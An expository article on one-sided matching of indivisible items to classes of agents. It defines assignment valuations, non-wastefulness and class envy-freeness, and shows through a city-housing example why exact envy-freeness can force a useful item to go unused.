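# Non-wastefulness and envy-freeness between classes of agents in one-sided matching of indivisible items

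## Items, agents and classes of agents

One-sided matching is the problem of assigning indivisible items to agents who have preferences over the items and can each use at most one. The items have no preferences over the agents. Standard examples are public housing, dormitory rooms and kindergarten places. In many of these settings, the agents also belong to groups whose treatment matters in its own right, such as city districts, income brackets or ethnic communities. The planner then wants to avoid leaving useful items unused and to avoid treating any group worse than another. The theory draws on matching, which studies how to pair members of two sets, and on fair division, which studies how to share goods among parties who value them differently.

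Suppose a city offers new flats to households from three districts, North, East and South. Each household needs one flat. One household wants to live near a school and another cannot manage stairs, so they value the flats differently. The problem is one-sided because the flats have no preferences over households and the city gives no household priority. Only the households' interests count, and the districts' interests count through them. *The popular assignment problem* (2021) contrasts this kind of problem with the marriage problem that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1962, in which everybody on each side has preferences over the people on the other. Assigning pupils to schools that rank applicants by distance or by siblings already enrolled is closer to the marriage problem.

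Benabbou, Chakraborty, Elkind and Zick (2019), in *Fairness Towards Groups of Agents in the Allocation of Indivisible Items*, posed the problem of matching items to agents while being fair to groups fixed in advance. One of their examples was a university department that assigns graduate students to advisers and wants to spread the good pairings across its research clusters. The other was public housing in Singapore, where an estimated 82% of residents live in Housing and Development Board flats. The Board lets applicants choose flats in a random order and caps each ethnic group's share of every block. *The Price of Diversity in Assignment Problems* (Benabbou, Chakraborty et al., 2017) gives the caps as 87% for Chinese households, 25% for Malay households and, since 2010, 15% for Indian and other households. These caps take no account of how much anyone wants the flats. The 2019 paper suggested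 looking instead at how much each group benefits from the flats its members receive.

### The model

Let N be the set of agents and I the set of items. Each agent i has a nonnegative utility u_i(j) for each item j. A *matching* gives each item to at most one agent and each agent at most one item. An agent who has an item is *saturated*, meaning that they have no capacity for another.

The words "at most" allow some households to end up without a flat and some flats to stay empty, so the city can withhold a flat. The house allocation problem in *Fair Societies* (2025) is stricter because every agent gets exactly one house.

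Each agent belongs to exactly one of the *classes* N_1, …, N_k, which Benabbou and her co-authors call "types". The planner knows the classes beforehand and cannot change them. Membership does not affect what an agent wants. A household from North cares about its own flat and gains nothing when a neighbour gets one. The model therefore differs from those in which a group receives a park or a library that all its members enjoy.

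Utilities can be binary or general. With *binary utilities*, an item is worth 1 to an agent who likes it and 0 to one who does not. This is cruder than real preferences but close to how some allocation systems work. Benabbou, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations for Matroid Rank Valuations*, point out that applicants in Singapore in effect approve a set of flats by selecting a block, and cannot express a finer preference. *General utilities* can be any non-negative numbers, such as the scores that a department computes for each pair of student and adviser. They carry more information, but adding one household's 6 to another's 5 makes sense only if the two numbers measure the same thing.

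### What a set of items is worth to a class

To compare how districts fare, the city needs a number for what a district can get out of a given set of flats. Take North to be a class of two households, A and B, and let there be three flats with these utilities:

| | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Flat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household A | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Household B | 5 | 2 | 0 |

If North receives flats 1 and 2, it can use them in two ways. With A in flat 1 and B in flat 2 the total is 6 + 2 = 8. With A in flat 2 and B in flat 1 it is 4 + 5 = 9. The second is better, so the pair of flats is worth 9 to North. The general rule is the same. The *assignment valuation* of class p for a set of items S is

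v_p(S) = the maximum, over all matchings between N_p and S, of the sum of u_i(j) over the matched pairs (i, j),

and v_p of the empty set is 0. With binary utilities this is simply the largest number of members who can each have an item they like. Standard algorithms for maximum-weight matching compute it quickly even for large classes. The term is the one that Yokoyama and Igarashi (2025), in *Asymptotic Existence of Class Envy-free Matchings*, use. Hosseini, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Class Fairness in Online Matching*, speak of an "optimistic valuation", because the number presupposes that the class would share out the items among its members in the best possible way.

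That presupposition may fail for the items a class actually has. If the city puts A in flat 1 and B in flat 2, North's households get a total value of 8, although a different assignment of the same flats could give them 9. The 2019 paper by Benabbou and her co-authors rules this out by defining an allocation to include a best matching within each class. Hosseini and colleagues study items that arrive one after another and cannot be reassigned, so they distinguish the value a class realises from the value it could have had.

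For North, every possible set of flats works out as follows.

| Flats that North holds | Best use | Value to North |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0 |
| 1 | A in 1 | 6 |
| 2 | A in 2 | 4 |
| 3 | A in 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | A in 2, B in 1 | 9 |
| 1 and 3 | A in 3, B in 1 | 8 |
| 2 and 3 | A in 3, B in 2 | 5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | A in 2, B in 1, flat 3 empty | 9 |

The valuation is not *additive*, which means that the value of a set is not the sum of the values of its items. Flats 1 and 2 are worth 6 and 4 alone but 9 together, and all three flats are worth 9, although their separate values add up to 13. This is because household A gets more value than the other household from every flat in the table, but it can live in only one of them.

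The *marginal value* of an item is the amount by which a class's valuation rises when the class receives that item on top of what it holds:

Δ_p(S; j) = v_p(S ∪ {j}) − v_p(S), for an item j outside S.

For an item that the class already holds, the marginal value is what the class would lose by giving it up. The marginal value of flat 3 depends on which other flats North has. Flat 3 adds 3 if North has nothing and 1 if North has only flat 2. It adds 2 if North has only flat 1, since A then moves to flat 3 and loses 3 units of utility, while B moves into flat 1 and gains 5. If North has both flats 1 and 2, flat 3 adds 0. A values it at 3 but already has a better flat, and no reassignment that uses flat 3 raises the total above the present 9.

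A planner cannot tell whether a class would benefit from another item by counting the members who still lack one. With general utilities, an item can add value even when every member is saturated. When North holds flats 2 and 3, both its households are saturated and the total is 5, yet flat 1 would add 4, because A could move to flat 2 and B to flat 1, leaving flat 3 empty. An item can also add nothing to a class that still has members without one. In an example from the 2020 paper by Benabbou and colleagues, the first of three members likes items 1 and 3, and the other two like only item 2. Items 1 and 2 together have value 2 for this class, while items 1 and 3 together have value 1. Once the class has item 1, item 3 adds nothing, even though two members still have no item.

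### Why returns diminish

In the North example, no flat becomes more valuable because North holds more flats. The same is true of every assignment valuation. Such a function is *submodular*, meaning that if S is contained in T, an item outside T adds at least as much to S as to T. The 2019 paper states this property without proof, as part of the folklore of matching theory. The property goes back to *Complements and Substitutes in the Optimal Assignment Problem* (Shapley, 1958), which showed that when men are paired with machines, two machines are substitutes for each other, and so are two men, while a man and a machine are complements.

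A short argument proves it. Let a class hold a set of flats S, and let i and j be two further flats. It is enough to show that

v_p(S ∪ {i}) + v_p(S ∪ {j}) ≥ v_p(S ∪ {i, j}) + v_p(S),

because rearranging this gives Δ_p(S; i) ≥ Δ_p(S ∪ {j}; i): flat i adds no more after the class has received j than before. Repeating the step for one extra flat after another covers any larger set.

We draw a best matching for S ∪ {i, j} as red lines between households and flats, and a best matching for S as blue lines on the same picture. If flat i has no red line, the red matching uses only flats in S ∪ {j} and the blue one uses only flats in S, so the inequality follows. The same reasoning applies if flat j has no red line. The remaining case is that both flats have red lines. Each household and each flat touches at most one red and one blue line, so the lines form separate paths and loops along which the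 colours alternate. Flats i and j have no blue lines, so each lies at the end of a path. These paths are different, because a path between two flats has an even number of lines, so one that starts with red at i would end with blue, and j has no blue line.

Swapping the two colours only along the path that starts at i turns the blue lines into a matching that uses i but not j, and the red lines into one that uses j but not i. The lines are still the same, so the two new matchings together have the same total value as the old ones. The best matchings for S ∪ {i} and for S ∪ {j} are worth at least as much as these, which proves the inequality.

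A class can always leave an item unused, so an extra item never lowers its valuation either. Together, these two properties mean that once an item's marginal value for a class falls to zero, it stays at zero however many more items the class receives. The item can become useful again only if the class gives up another item. With binary utilities, each additional item adds either 1 or 0.

### A class as a single agent

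Once v_p is defined, each class can be treated as a single "meta-agent" that receives a bundle of items and values it by v_p. The matching problem then becomes a fair division problem with k parties. Hajek (2007), in *Substitute Valuations*, describes the same kind of function in auction theory, as the pooled value of several buyers who each want a single good. Borst and Springer (2026), in *Beyond the Half-Approximation*, still treat each class as an agent in this way.

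The translation gives access to the fairness notions and algorithms of fair division, but much of that literature assumes additive valuations, and those of classes are usually not additive. A class with one member, for example, values a set at the worth of its best item. Additive valuations are still a special case, since Yokoyama and Igarashi obtain any additive valuation over m items from a class of m identical members, which has a member for every item. An impossibility proved for additive valuations therefore carries over to classes with general utilities, whereas a positive result needs a new proof. A guarantee that holds for all submodular valuations also holds for classes, but a submodular counterexample may not apply, since Paes Leme, in *Gross Substitutability*, exhibits submodular functions that no class could have.

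Treating a class as one agent also hides how its individual members fare. When North holds flats 1 and 2, the matching that maximizes the district's total utility gives flat 1 to B and flat 2 to A. A would rather have flat 1, but B would lose more by taking flat 2. The model also does not weight classes by size. Hosseini and colleagues intend their criteria to treat classes equally whether they have few members or many, although size does limit what a class can use. If no utility exceeds 1, a class's valuation cannot exceed the number of its members.

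The city in the example can now state its problem in terms of districts. It wants to avoid leaving a flat idle, or giving it to a district that gains nothing from it, when another district could use it. It also wants no district to be able to do better with another district's flats than with its own. Can the city always achieve both goals, and if not, how much of one must it give up to keep the other?

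## What counts as a wasted item

To leave no useful flat idle, the city needs a way to tell whether a flat is useful. The literature on classes uses the name non-wastefulness for two such tests. The class test is whether some class would gain from the item, and the agent test is whether some agent who still lacks an item likes it. The same matching can pass one test and fail the other. A matching that passes the class test is *non-wasteful*, and one that passes the agent test is *agent-level non-wasteful*.

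### Waste at the level of the class

Benabbou and her co-authors introduced the class test in *Fairness Towards Groups of Agents in the Allocation of Indivisible Items*. Let M_p be the set of items that class p holds. An item j is *wasted* if Δ_p(M_p; j) > 0 for some class p and, in addition, either

- no class holds j, or
- a class q other than p holds j, and Δ_q(M_q; j) = 0.

Suppose North would gain from flat 7. The city wastes the flat if it leaves it empty, or if it gives it to South when South's households could do equally well without it. But if South has the flat and gains anything from it, the flat is not wasted, even if North would gain a hundred times more. Yokoyama and Igarashi explain the condition as meaning that no item can be moved so that one class gains and no other loses.

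A flat can be wasted even while a household lives in it. Suppose South holds flats 8 and 9, and only one household in South wants either flat, and it likes both equally. It lives in flat 8, and flat 9 is empty. South could give up flat 8 and the household would be no worse off, because it could move to flat 9. If a household in North has no flat and likes flat 8, then flat 8 is wasted.

Benabbou and her co-authors overlook this in the running example of their 2019 paper. One class holds items 1 and 6, and one of its members can use either. The other class can use only item 6. The paper calls the allocation wasteful if the member has item 1 and non-wasteful if the member has item 6. By the paper's own definition, item 6 is wasted in both cases, because the class loses nothing by giving it up.

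The test is simpler for additive valuations, because an item adds the same value whatever else its holder has. In *Almost Envy-Freeness for Additive Mixed Manna with Entitlements* (2026), an allocation is non-wasteful if every item that somebody values positively goes to an agent who values it positively. For classes, whether an item is wasted depends on everything else that each class holds.

### Waste at the level of the agent

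Hosseini and colleagues work with binary utilities and use a condition that does not mention classes. A matching is agent-level non-wasteful if no unmatched agent likes an unassigned item. Graph theorists call such a matching *maximal*, meaning that no pair can be added without breaking up an existing one. *Fairness and Efficiency in Online Class Matching* (Hajiaghayi, Chashm Jahan and colleagues, 2024) adopts the same definition. Both papers study items that arrive one at a time and cannot change hands later, so gains that depend on reassignment are impossible.

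The condition makes sense only if every agent who has an item likes it. Otherwise the city could give a household a flat it has no use for, leave the flat it wants empty, and still meet the condition. *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment* (Basteck and Ehlers, 2026) avoids this problem in a similar definition by also counting an unacceptable assignment as waste.

A matching can be non-wasteful at the agent level and still waste an item at the class level. Suppose agents a1 and a2 form one class, a1 likes items o1 and o2, a2 likes only o1, and a1 holds o1. Item o2 is unassigned, but the only unsaturated agent, a2, does not like it, so the matching is agent-level non-wasteful. The class could raise its value from 1 to 2 by giving o2 to a1 and o1 to a2, so o2 is wasted at the class level.

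The reverse cannot happen, because under binary utilities every non-wasteful matching is also agent-level non-wasteful. Suppose that an unsaturated agent i in class p likes an item o that no agent has. Class p cannot hold o, since it already makes the best use of its items and adding the pair (i, o) would improve its matching. If p received o, adding this pair would increase the value of its matching by 1, so the marginal value of o for p is 1. Item o is therefore wasted if no class holds it. It is also wasted if another class holds it, because that class doesn't use it and so gains nothing from it.

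The argument also works for general utilities if "likes" means "values above zero", but the agent-level test then detects very little waste. If North's two households live in flats 2 and 3 and flat 1 is empty, the agent-level test finds no waste because both households are saturated. The class test counts flat 1 as wasted, since it would add 4 to North's value.

### The same agents in different classes

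Suppose instead that a1 and a2 are in different classes, with a1 still holding o1 and o2 still idle. The class of a1 has no use for o2 because its only member is saturated, and the class of a2 has no use for it either. Item o1 is not wasted because a1 gains from it. The matching is therefore non-wasteful, even though the same swap as before would still serve both agents.

The class test thus counts gains from reassigning items within a class but not across classes. If all agents form a single class, a non-wasteful matching must have the largest possible total value, because no leftover item would raise that value on its own and, by submodularity, adding all of them together would not raise it either. The class test reduces to the agent-level test when each agent is a separate class, utilities are binary, and each class holds at most one item, which its member likes.

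### Handing out every item

*Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2025) notes that most results in fair division require complete allocations, which hand out every item, and that this keeps goods from going to waste. For classes, completeness is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent waste. If the city has more flats than households, some must stay empty, and nobody is worse off for it. The city can also hand out every flat and still waste one by giving it to a district where nobody wants to live in it. Benabbou and her co-authors call an allocation type-complete if every item belongs to some class, and point out that an item may still have no user within its class. Some standard algorithms for limiting envy waste items in this way.

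Handing out a useless item can even create waste. In the example with two classes, suppose the planner also gives the idle item o2 to the class of a1. That class could now get the same value from o2 alone, so its marginal value for o1 falls to zero. The class of a2 would gain from o1, so o1 is wasted.

### Pareto optimality and total welfare

An allocation is *Pareto optimal* between classes if no other allocation makes some class better off and none worse off. The 2019 paper proves that every Pareto optimal allocation is non-wasteful. If an item is wasted, the planner can move it to a class that gains from it. The previous holder, if any, loses nothing, so the new allocation is better for one class and worse for none.

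The converse is false, as the example with a1 and a2 in different classes shows. The allocation there is non-wasteful, yet giving o2 to a1 and o1 to a2 leaves the first class at value 1 and raises the second from 0 to 1. This improvement requires moving two items at once, while the waste test considers moving one item at a time. Benabbou and her co-authors try to show that the converse is false with their running example, but it fails because item 6 is wasted in it.

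Maximum total welfare is generally a stronger requirement than Pareto optimality. An allocation with the highest possible sum of class values is Pareto optimal, since improving one class's value without lowering another's would raise the sum. But if there is a single flat, which one district values at 1 and another at 100, giving it to the first district is Pareto optimal even though total welfare is 1 instead of 100.

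With binary utilities, a matching is Pareto optimal exactly when it has maximum size. If a larger matching exists, the edges that belong to only one of the two matchings form paths and cycles, and at least one path has one more edge from the larger matching than from the original. Switching to the larger matching's edges along that path gives an item to one more agent, while every agent who had an item still has one they like. That agent's class gains and no class loses, so the original matching was not Pareto optimal.

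### At least half of the maximum

With binary utilities, an agent-level non-wasteful matching loses at most half of the maximum total utility, a standard result that both Hosseini and colleagues and Hajiaghayi and colleagues report.

Let M be an agent-level non-wasteful matching and M* a largest possible one. Take any pair in M*, say agent i with item j. M must already use i or j, because otherwise an unsaturated agent would like an unassigned item. So every pair in M* shares an agent or an item with some pair in M. A pair in M contains only one agent and one item, and each of them appears in at most one pair of M*. It can therefore overlap with at most two pairs of M*. Hence

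|M*| ≤ 2|M|.

The example with a1 and a2 attains the bound because it matches one pair where two are possible. A hundred separate copies match 100 pairs out of a possible 200, so the fraction lost does not shrink as the market grows.

The bound also applies to non-wasteful matchings, since they are all agent-level non-wasteful. It does not improve for them in general, because the example remains non-wasteful when the two agents belong to different classes. With general utilities, there is no such guarantee. The flat is not wasted when it goes to the district that values it at 1 instead of the one that values it at 100, even though the city obtains only 1% of the possible value.

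### The term in school choice and object allocation

The term "non-wasteful" predates the literature on classes of agents. *Strategy-proof Pareto-improvement* (Alva and Manjunath, 2016) credits it to *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (Balinski and Sönmez, 1999), a study of student placement. The survey *Matching, Allocation, and Exchange of Discrete Resources* gives Balinski and Sönmez's definition, under which a matching is non-wasteful if no student prefers a school with an empty place to her own assignment.

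The Balinski–Sönmez condition differs from both tests for classes. If flat 1 is empty while A lives in flat 3 and B in flat 2, flat 1 is wasted under this condition, because both households prefer it to what they have. Now suppose North holds only flat 1, with A living in it, and flat 3 is empty. Flat 3 is not wasted under the condition, because A prefers flat 1 and B has no use for flat 3. It is wasted under the class test, because it would add 2 to North's value.

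Balinski and Sönmez paired non-wastefulness with a fairness condition from the start. A student has *justified envy* if she prefers another student's place and has the better exam score for it. According to the survey, a placement is stable in the sense of Gale and Shapley exactly when it is non-wasteful, leaves no justified envy and gives no student a place she would rather refuse. Such placements always exist. Fairness and non-wastefulness are compatible here because a student who misses a place has no justified envy toward someone with a higher score for it. In the one-sided problem no district has such a priority, so the two conditions can't be reconciled in this way.

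Later authors have adapted the condition in several ways. Basteck and Ehlers distinguish the Balinski–Sönmez condition from *weak non-wastefulness*, under which an idle object counts as waste only if an agent with no object wants it. This is essentially the agent-level test. Alva and Manjunath consider the case of a1 and a2, with a1 indifferent between the two items, and argue that it should count as wasteful under a sensible definition. In their version, an allocation is wasteful if some other allocation uses an object more fully, makes one agent better off and harms nobody. The other allocation may reassign objects among agents of any class. In *Distributional Preferences for Market Design* (2026), the term applies to a school's rule for choosing among applicants, which is non-wasteful if it fills every seat for which there is an applicant.

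*Strategy-proof stochastic assignment* (Erdil, 2014) extended non-wastefulness to lotteries. A lottery is wasteful if an object has a chance of going unassigned while some agent has a chance of receiving something they like less than that object. This can happen even if every assignment the lottery might produce is non-wasteful by the ordinary definition.

Basteck and Ehlers give an example in which four agents choose among objects a, b and c in random order. Agent 1 wants a, then c; agent 2 wants b, then c; and agents 3 and 4 want b, then a. Nobody passes over an acceptable object, so no draw is wasteful. But c is left unassigned in 4 of the 24 possible orders, and agent 1, who would accept it, gets nothing in 4 others. Martini (2016) proved in *Strategy-proof and fair assignment is wasteful* that any mechanism must have some waste of Erdil's kind if it gives agents with the same preferences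 equal chances and is *strategy-proof*, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences.

### When a planner should insist on it

Non-wastefulness is a reasonable requirement because ending waste makes no class worse off. A district that loses a flat it had no use for has no grounds for complaint. The condition also keeps fairness requirements from becoming trivial. As Hosseini and colleagues observe, an empty matching leaves no class envious of another, so a planner could otherwise achieve envy-freeness by assigning no items.

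Strategy-proof mechanisms give another reason. Alva and Manjunath show that if such a mechanism is non-wasteful and never forces an unwanted object on anyone, no other strategy-proof mechanism can make some agents better off without harming others. If it is wasteful, another strategy-proof mechanism may improve on it, but only by giving objects to more agents.

The case for ending waste is weaker when it requires people to move. Filling flat 3 in North raises the district's total by 2, but only if household A moves from a flat it values at 6 to one it values at 3. A city that answers to households as well as districts might reasonably leave flat 3 empty. The model also gives an empty flat no value, which is wrong if the city can offer it to next year's applicants.

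Fairness can also make it worthwhile to leave an item unassigned. In an example from the 2019 paper, a class of two agents values items 1 and 2 at 2 each, items 3 and 4 at 4 each, and item 5 at 1. A class of three values the same items at 0, 0, 8, 8 and 1. The planner allows limited envy, so each class must value its own items at least as highly as the other class's items after one suitable item is removed from the latter. The highest total value under this rule is 20, with items 1 and 2 going to the smaller class, items 3 and 4 to the larger, and item 5 to neither.

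The third member of the larger class could use item 5, but giving it to that member would break the rule. The smaller class has a value of 4 and would value the larger class's items at 5 or more, whichever one the planner set aside. The best non-wasteful matching that respects the rule gives items 1 and 3 to the smaller class and the rest to the larger, for a total of 15. (The paper prints 17, but the utilities it lists add up to 15.) Putting item 5 to use therefore lowers the two classes' combined value by 5.

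## What counts as envy between classes

The city's second demand is that no district could do better with another district's flats than with its own. Let M_q again be the set of items that class q holds, and let u_p(M) be the total utility that the members of class p get in a matching M. Class p *envies* class q if

u_p(M) < v_p(M_q).

Class p envies class q if the best matching of q's items to p's members would give p more than it has now. A matching is *class envy-free* (CEF) if no class envies another. Benabbou and her co-authors introduced this comparison in *Fairness Towards Groups of Agents in the Allocation of Indivisible Items*, and Borst and Springer still use it.

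Both sides of the inequality use the utilities of class p, so the city doesn't have to compare North's utility with South's. If every household in North doubled its utility figures, North would envy the same districts as before.

Let South have two households, C and D, alongside A and B in North:

| | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Flat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (North) | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| B (North) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
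| C (South) | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| D (South) | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Three ways of dividing the flats give the following values, if each district makes the best use of what it holds.

| North's flats | South's flats | North's value | North's value for South's flats | South's value | South's value for North's flats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 3 |

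In the first division, each district envies the other, although North holds more flats and no flat is wasted. Exchanging their sets of flats gives the second division, which is class envy-free and better for both districts. When two classes envy each other, such an exchange always makes both better off, so a matching with mutual envy is never Pareto optimal. In the third division, only North envies the other district, and an exchange would leave South worse off by 6.

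The left-hand side of the definition is the utility that the members actually get. In the earlier example, North gets only 8 from flats 1 and 2, although they could give it 9. If South holds two flats identical to these, North envies South because it could get 9 from South's flats. Yokoyama and Igarashi note that if classes may reassign their items internally, one can replace u_p(M) with v_p(M_p). North then no longer envies South, since it values both pairs of flats at 9.

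Definitions also differ on whether to count items that a class holds but does not use. Yokoyama and Igarashi count only the items matched to q's members. Benabbou and her co-authors count everything in q's bundle, so an empty flat in South's stock can add to North's envy. Under either definition, a flat that the city gives to no district causes no envy.

### Best-case and worst-case comparisons

Class envy-freeness is a demanding condition because the comparison uses the optimistic valuation. North must have no reason to want South's flats, even assuming it would make the best possible use of them.

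Hosseini and colleagues also define a pessimistic alternative for binary utilities, in which a class values another class's items by the smallest *maximal* matching between its own members and those items. A matching is maximal if no further pair can be added to it. Suppose agent a1 likes items o1 and o3, agent a2 likes only o1, and another class holds both items. At best, a1 takes o3 and a2 takes o1, for a value of 2. At worst, a1 takes o1 and a2 gets nothing, for a value of 1. If the class of a1 and a2 currently has a value of 1, it envies the other class under the optimistic comparison but not under the pessimistic one.

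The two comparisons differ by at most a factor of two, because every maximal matching is at least half as large as the largest one, by the argument given earlier for agent-level non-wasteful matchings. A class with no pessimistic envy therefore has at least half the maximum value it could get from any other class's items.

If a district can arrange moves among its own households, the optimistic comparison treats both sets of flats equally, because it assumes the best use of each. It is a stricter test when items arrive one at a time and nobody can exchange them later. The class's actual value then reflects early assignments that turned out badly, while the hypothetical value of the other class's items does not. The pessimistic comparison removes the hypothetical value's advantage, but it requires finding the smallest maximal matching. That problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast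 method that works in every case.

Hosseini and colleagues asked whether the pessimistic comparison would reconcile fairness with agent-level non-wastefulness when items arrive one at a time. They proved that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee both, even if a class may disregard one of the other class's items.

### Classes whose members all have an item

With binary utilities, a class cannot envy another class if each of its members has an item they like. If the class has n_p members, its value is then n_p, the most that any set of items could give it. So if a city gives everyone a flat they like, no district envies another.

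This fails when some items are worth more than others. In the five-item example above, the two members of the smaller class are matched to items 1 and 2, which give the class a value of 4. It could get 8 from items 3 and 4, which the larger class holds, so the smaller class envies the larger one even though both its members have items.

### Classes of different sizes

Class envy-freeness ignores how many members a class has. Hosseini and colleagues give the example of a food bank that supplies charities in several communities. They do not want a community to be treated better because it has many more charities than another. The case for ignoring size is weaker when the agents are households, because a larger district has more people to house.

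Comparing averages instead of totals does not change whether one class envies another. Class p envies class q if u_p(M) < v_p(M_q). Both sides measure value for the same households, first in their own flats and then in South's, so averaging divides both sides by n_p and leaves the condition unchanged.

The result changes only if the size of the other class enters as well. Chakraborty, Igarashi and colleagues (2019), in *Weighted Envy-Freeness in Indivisible Item Allocation*, give each party a weight that represents its entitlement. If one investor paid three fifths of the cost of a facility and two others paid a fifth each, the first might expect a share worth at least three times as much to her as either of the others. The weight of a group can be its size. Class p then has no *weighted envy* towards class q if

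v_p(M_p) / n_p ≥ v_p(M_q) / n_q.

Suppose North has 30 households, South has 10, and the city has 20 identical flats that everyone likes. If all 20 flats must be occupied, the only class envy-free division is ten each. South cannot use more than ten flats, so North gets at least ten. South's households could fill ten of North's flats, so South needs ten of its own to avoid envy. Every household in South then has a flat, but only a third of those in North do.

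Under the weighted condition, North must have at least three times as many flats as South, so South can have at most five. South could use ten of North's flats, which is one third of a flat for each of North's 30 households. South therefore needs at least one third of a flat for each of its own ten households, which means at least four flats. The possible divisions are 15 to 5 and 16 to 4. Neither is class envy-free, because South would rather have North's flats.

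Weighted envy differs from wanting to exchange. If North has 12 flats and South has 8, North has weighted envy because 12/30 is less than 8/10, yet an exchange would leave it with four fewer flats. South has no weighted envy but would gain two flats from the exchange. Chakraborty and colleagues make the same point with three identical items and parties of weights 3 and 1.

The weighted condition is also often harder to meet, as Chakraborty and colleagues found in experiments. *Weighted Envy-Freeness Revisited* (2025) proposes a condition that combines the ordinary and weighted comparisons to make fair allocations more likely. Most of Chakraborty and colleagues' positive results assume additive valuations. They show that for submodular valuations even a relaxed form of the weighted condition can be impossible to satisfy, although a submodular counterexample does not necessarily apply to classes.

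### Members who get nothing

Because the comparison adds up utilities, one member's gain can offset the losses of others. Suppose East has three households. One lives in a flat it values at 10, and the other two have no flat. West holds three flats, and each household in East values each of them at 3. East could get a total of 9 from West's flats, which is less than the 10 it has now, so it does not envy West. This cannot happen with binary utilities, because a class's value is then the number of its members who have an item they like, though it still does not matter which members those are.

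Fairness between individuals would prevent envy between classes. Suppose every household likes its own flat at least as much as any other household's. If North's households moved into South's flats, none would gain, so North's total could not rise. Aleksandrov and Walsh (2018), in *Group Envy Freeness and Group Pareto Efficiency in Fair Division*, prove a similar result for groups that compare average utilities. They require fairness between all groups of given sizes because the planner may not know which groups matter, and they show that this requirement becomes weaker as the groups grow.

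The converse is false. In the earlier example, A still prefers B's flat under North's best use of flats 1 and 2, even if North envies no other district. Exact fairness between individuals is also often impossible, as when two households both want the only flat.

*For One and All* (Scarlett, Teh and Zick, 2023) combines relaxed versions of individual and group fairness. In its model, agents can receive any number of goods and value them additively, and each group's weight is its size. Envy between agents is allowed if removing one suitable good would eliminate it, and so is weighted envy between groups.

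Neither condition guarantees the other. Suppose two groups of two agents share four goods that everybody values at 1,000, 1,000, 1 and 1. If each agent gets one good, the individual condition holds, because setting aside an agent's only good leaves nothing to envy. But if both valuable goods go to the same group, the condition between groups fails, because the other group gets a value of 2 from its own goods and would still get 1,000 from the first group's goods after setting one aside.

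An allocation can meet both conditions when the members of each group value the goods alike. The procedure of Scarlett and colleagues gives each turn to the group with the fewest goods per member, and the member of that group with the fewest goods picks a favourite. If members' values differ, the procedure still satisfies the individual condition but guarantees only a third of the group standard. For that case, Scarlett and colleagues replace the best-case comparison with an average one, in which each of the other group's goods goes to a random member.

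A stricter group condition, which requires envy between groups to disappear whichever good is set aside, can conflict with individual fairness even when all agents have the same values. Suppose the four goods are worth 1,000, 1, 1 and 1. The individual condition requires each agent to get one good, so the group without the valuable good still envies the other group when a good worth 1 is set aside.

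These results offer little protection to a household without a flat. If each household can have at most one flat, every matching satisfies the individual condition, because once a household's only flat is removed, others have nothing left to envy. A city that wants to protect individual households needs a different safeguard.

One alternative to adding up utilities is to count satisfied members. *Democratic Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods* (Segal-Halevi and Suksompong, 2017) considers the fraction of each group that finds the allocation fair. With two groups, some allocation always satisfies at least half the members of each, if a member may disregard one of the other group's goods, and no larger fraction can be guaranteed. However, the result assumes that members share all of their group's goods, as a family shares a house and garden, so it does not carry over to flats that each house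 one household.

### Justified envy in school choice

In school choice, envy counts only if it is justified, meaning that the student also has higher priority for the place she prefers. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) traces the term "justified envy" to work by Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez in 2003. Class envy does not depend on priorities, but it compares sums of utility, whereas justified envy requires only the order of each student's preferences, not their utilities.

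Avoiding justified envy can also conflict with non-wastefulness. When the only limits are the colleges' own capacities, Gale and Shapley's deferred acceptance procedure avoids both justified envy and waste, as Cho, Kimura and colleagues (2024) note in *Fairness and efficiency trade-off in two-sided matching*. Additional limits, such as regional caps, can make it impossible to avoid both. Wakasugi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Compatible k-Relaxations of Fairness and Non-Wastefulness Under Hereditary Constraints*, give an example with two students and two colleges in a region that may admit only one student. Each student's favourite college ranks the other student higher. If a student attends her favourite, the other has justified envy. If she attends the other college, she could move to her favourite without breaking the cap, so a seat there is wasted. Admitting nobody is also wasteful.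 Wakasugi, Sun and colleagues make the two conditions compatible by relaxing both. Up to k students may have justified envy towards any one student, and a seat that someone wants may stay empty only if filling it would draw objections from more than k others. A matching that satisfies both relaxed conditions always exists, but in general neither condition can be tightened by even one student.

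## Why exact envy-freeness can force waste

The city's two demands can conflict. In the smallest case, there is one flat and two classes, each with one household that wants it. Both Hosseini et al. and Yokoyama and Igarashi use this case to show that class envy-freeness may require the planner to leave a useful item unused.

### One flat, two households

Suppose household A is the only member of North, household C is the only member of South, and both value the flat above zero. There are three possible matchings. If A gets the flat, South has a value of 0 and could get more from what North holds, so South envies North. If C gets it, North envies South for the same reason. If neither gets it, neither district envies the other, but the flat is wasted because giving it to either household would raise that district's value.

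This argument makes five assumptions. An empty flat counts as waste if somebody wants it. The flat goes whole to one household. The city looks for envy in the final outcome, not in each household's chances beforehand. The city has nothing else to distribute. Any envy, however slight, breaks the rule. A planner who drops any one of these assumptions can avoid the contradiction.

Discarding the flat gives up the first assumption. Discarding items can always eliminate envy, since nobody envies anyone in an empty matching, and it can be harmless. Bredereck, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Efficient Envy-Free Partial Allocations of Indivisible Goods*, describe a firm with one more laptop than it has employees. If the firm hands out every laptop, somebody gets two and the others envy them, so it should keep one back. In the matching model, the spare laptop would not count as waste, since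 each employee can use only one. Withholding the city's only flat is wasteful, because a household goes without a home it could have had.

Splitting the flat gives up the second assumption. Hosseini and colleagues also study divisible items. If the flat were divisible, each household could receive half and would value the other's half the same as its own, with nothing left over. More generally, as Benabbou and colleagues note, Hal Varian showed in 1974 that divisible goods always have an allocation that is both envy-free and Pareto optimal, under mild assumptions about valuations. A food bank can come close to this by dividing a delivery, but a city can hardly divide a flat between two households.

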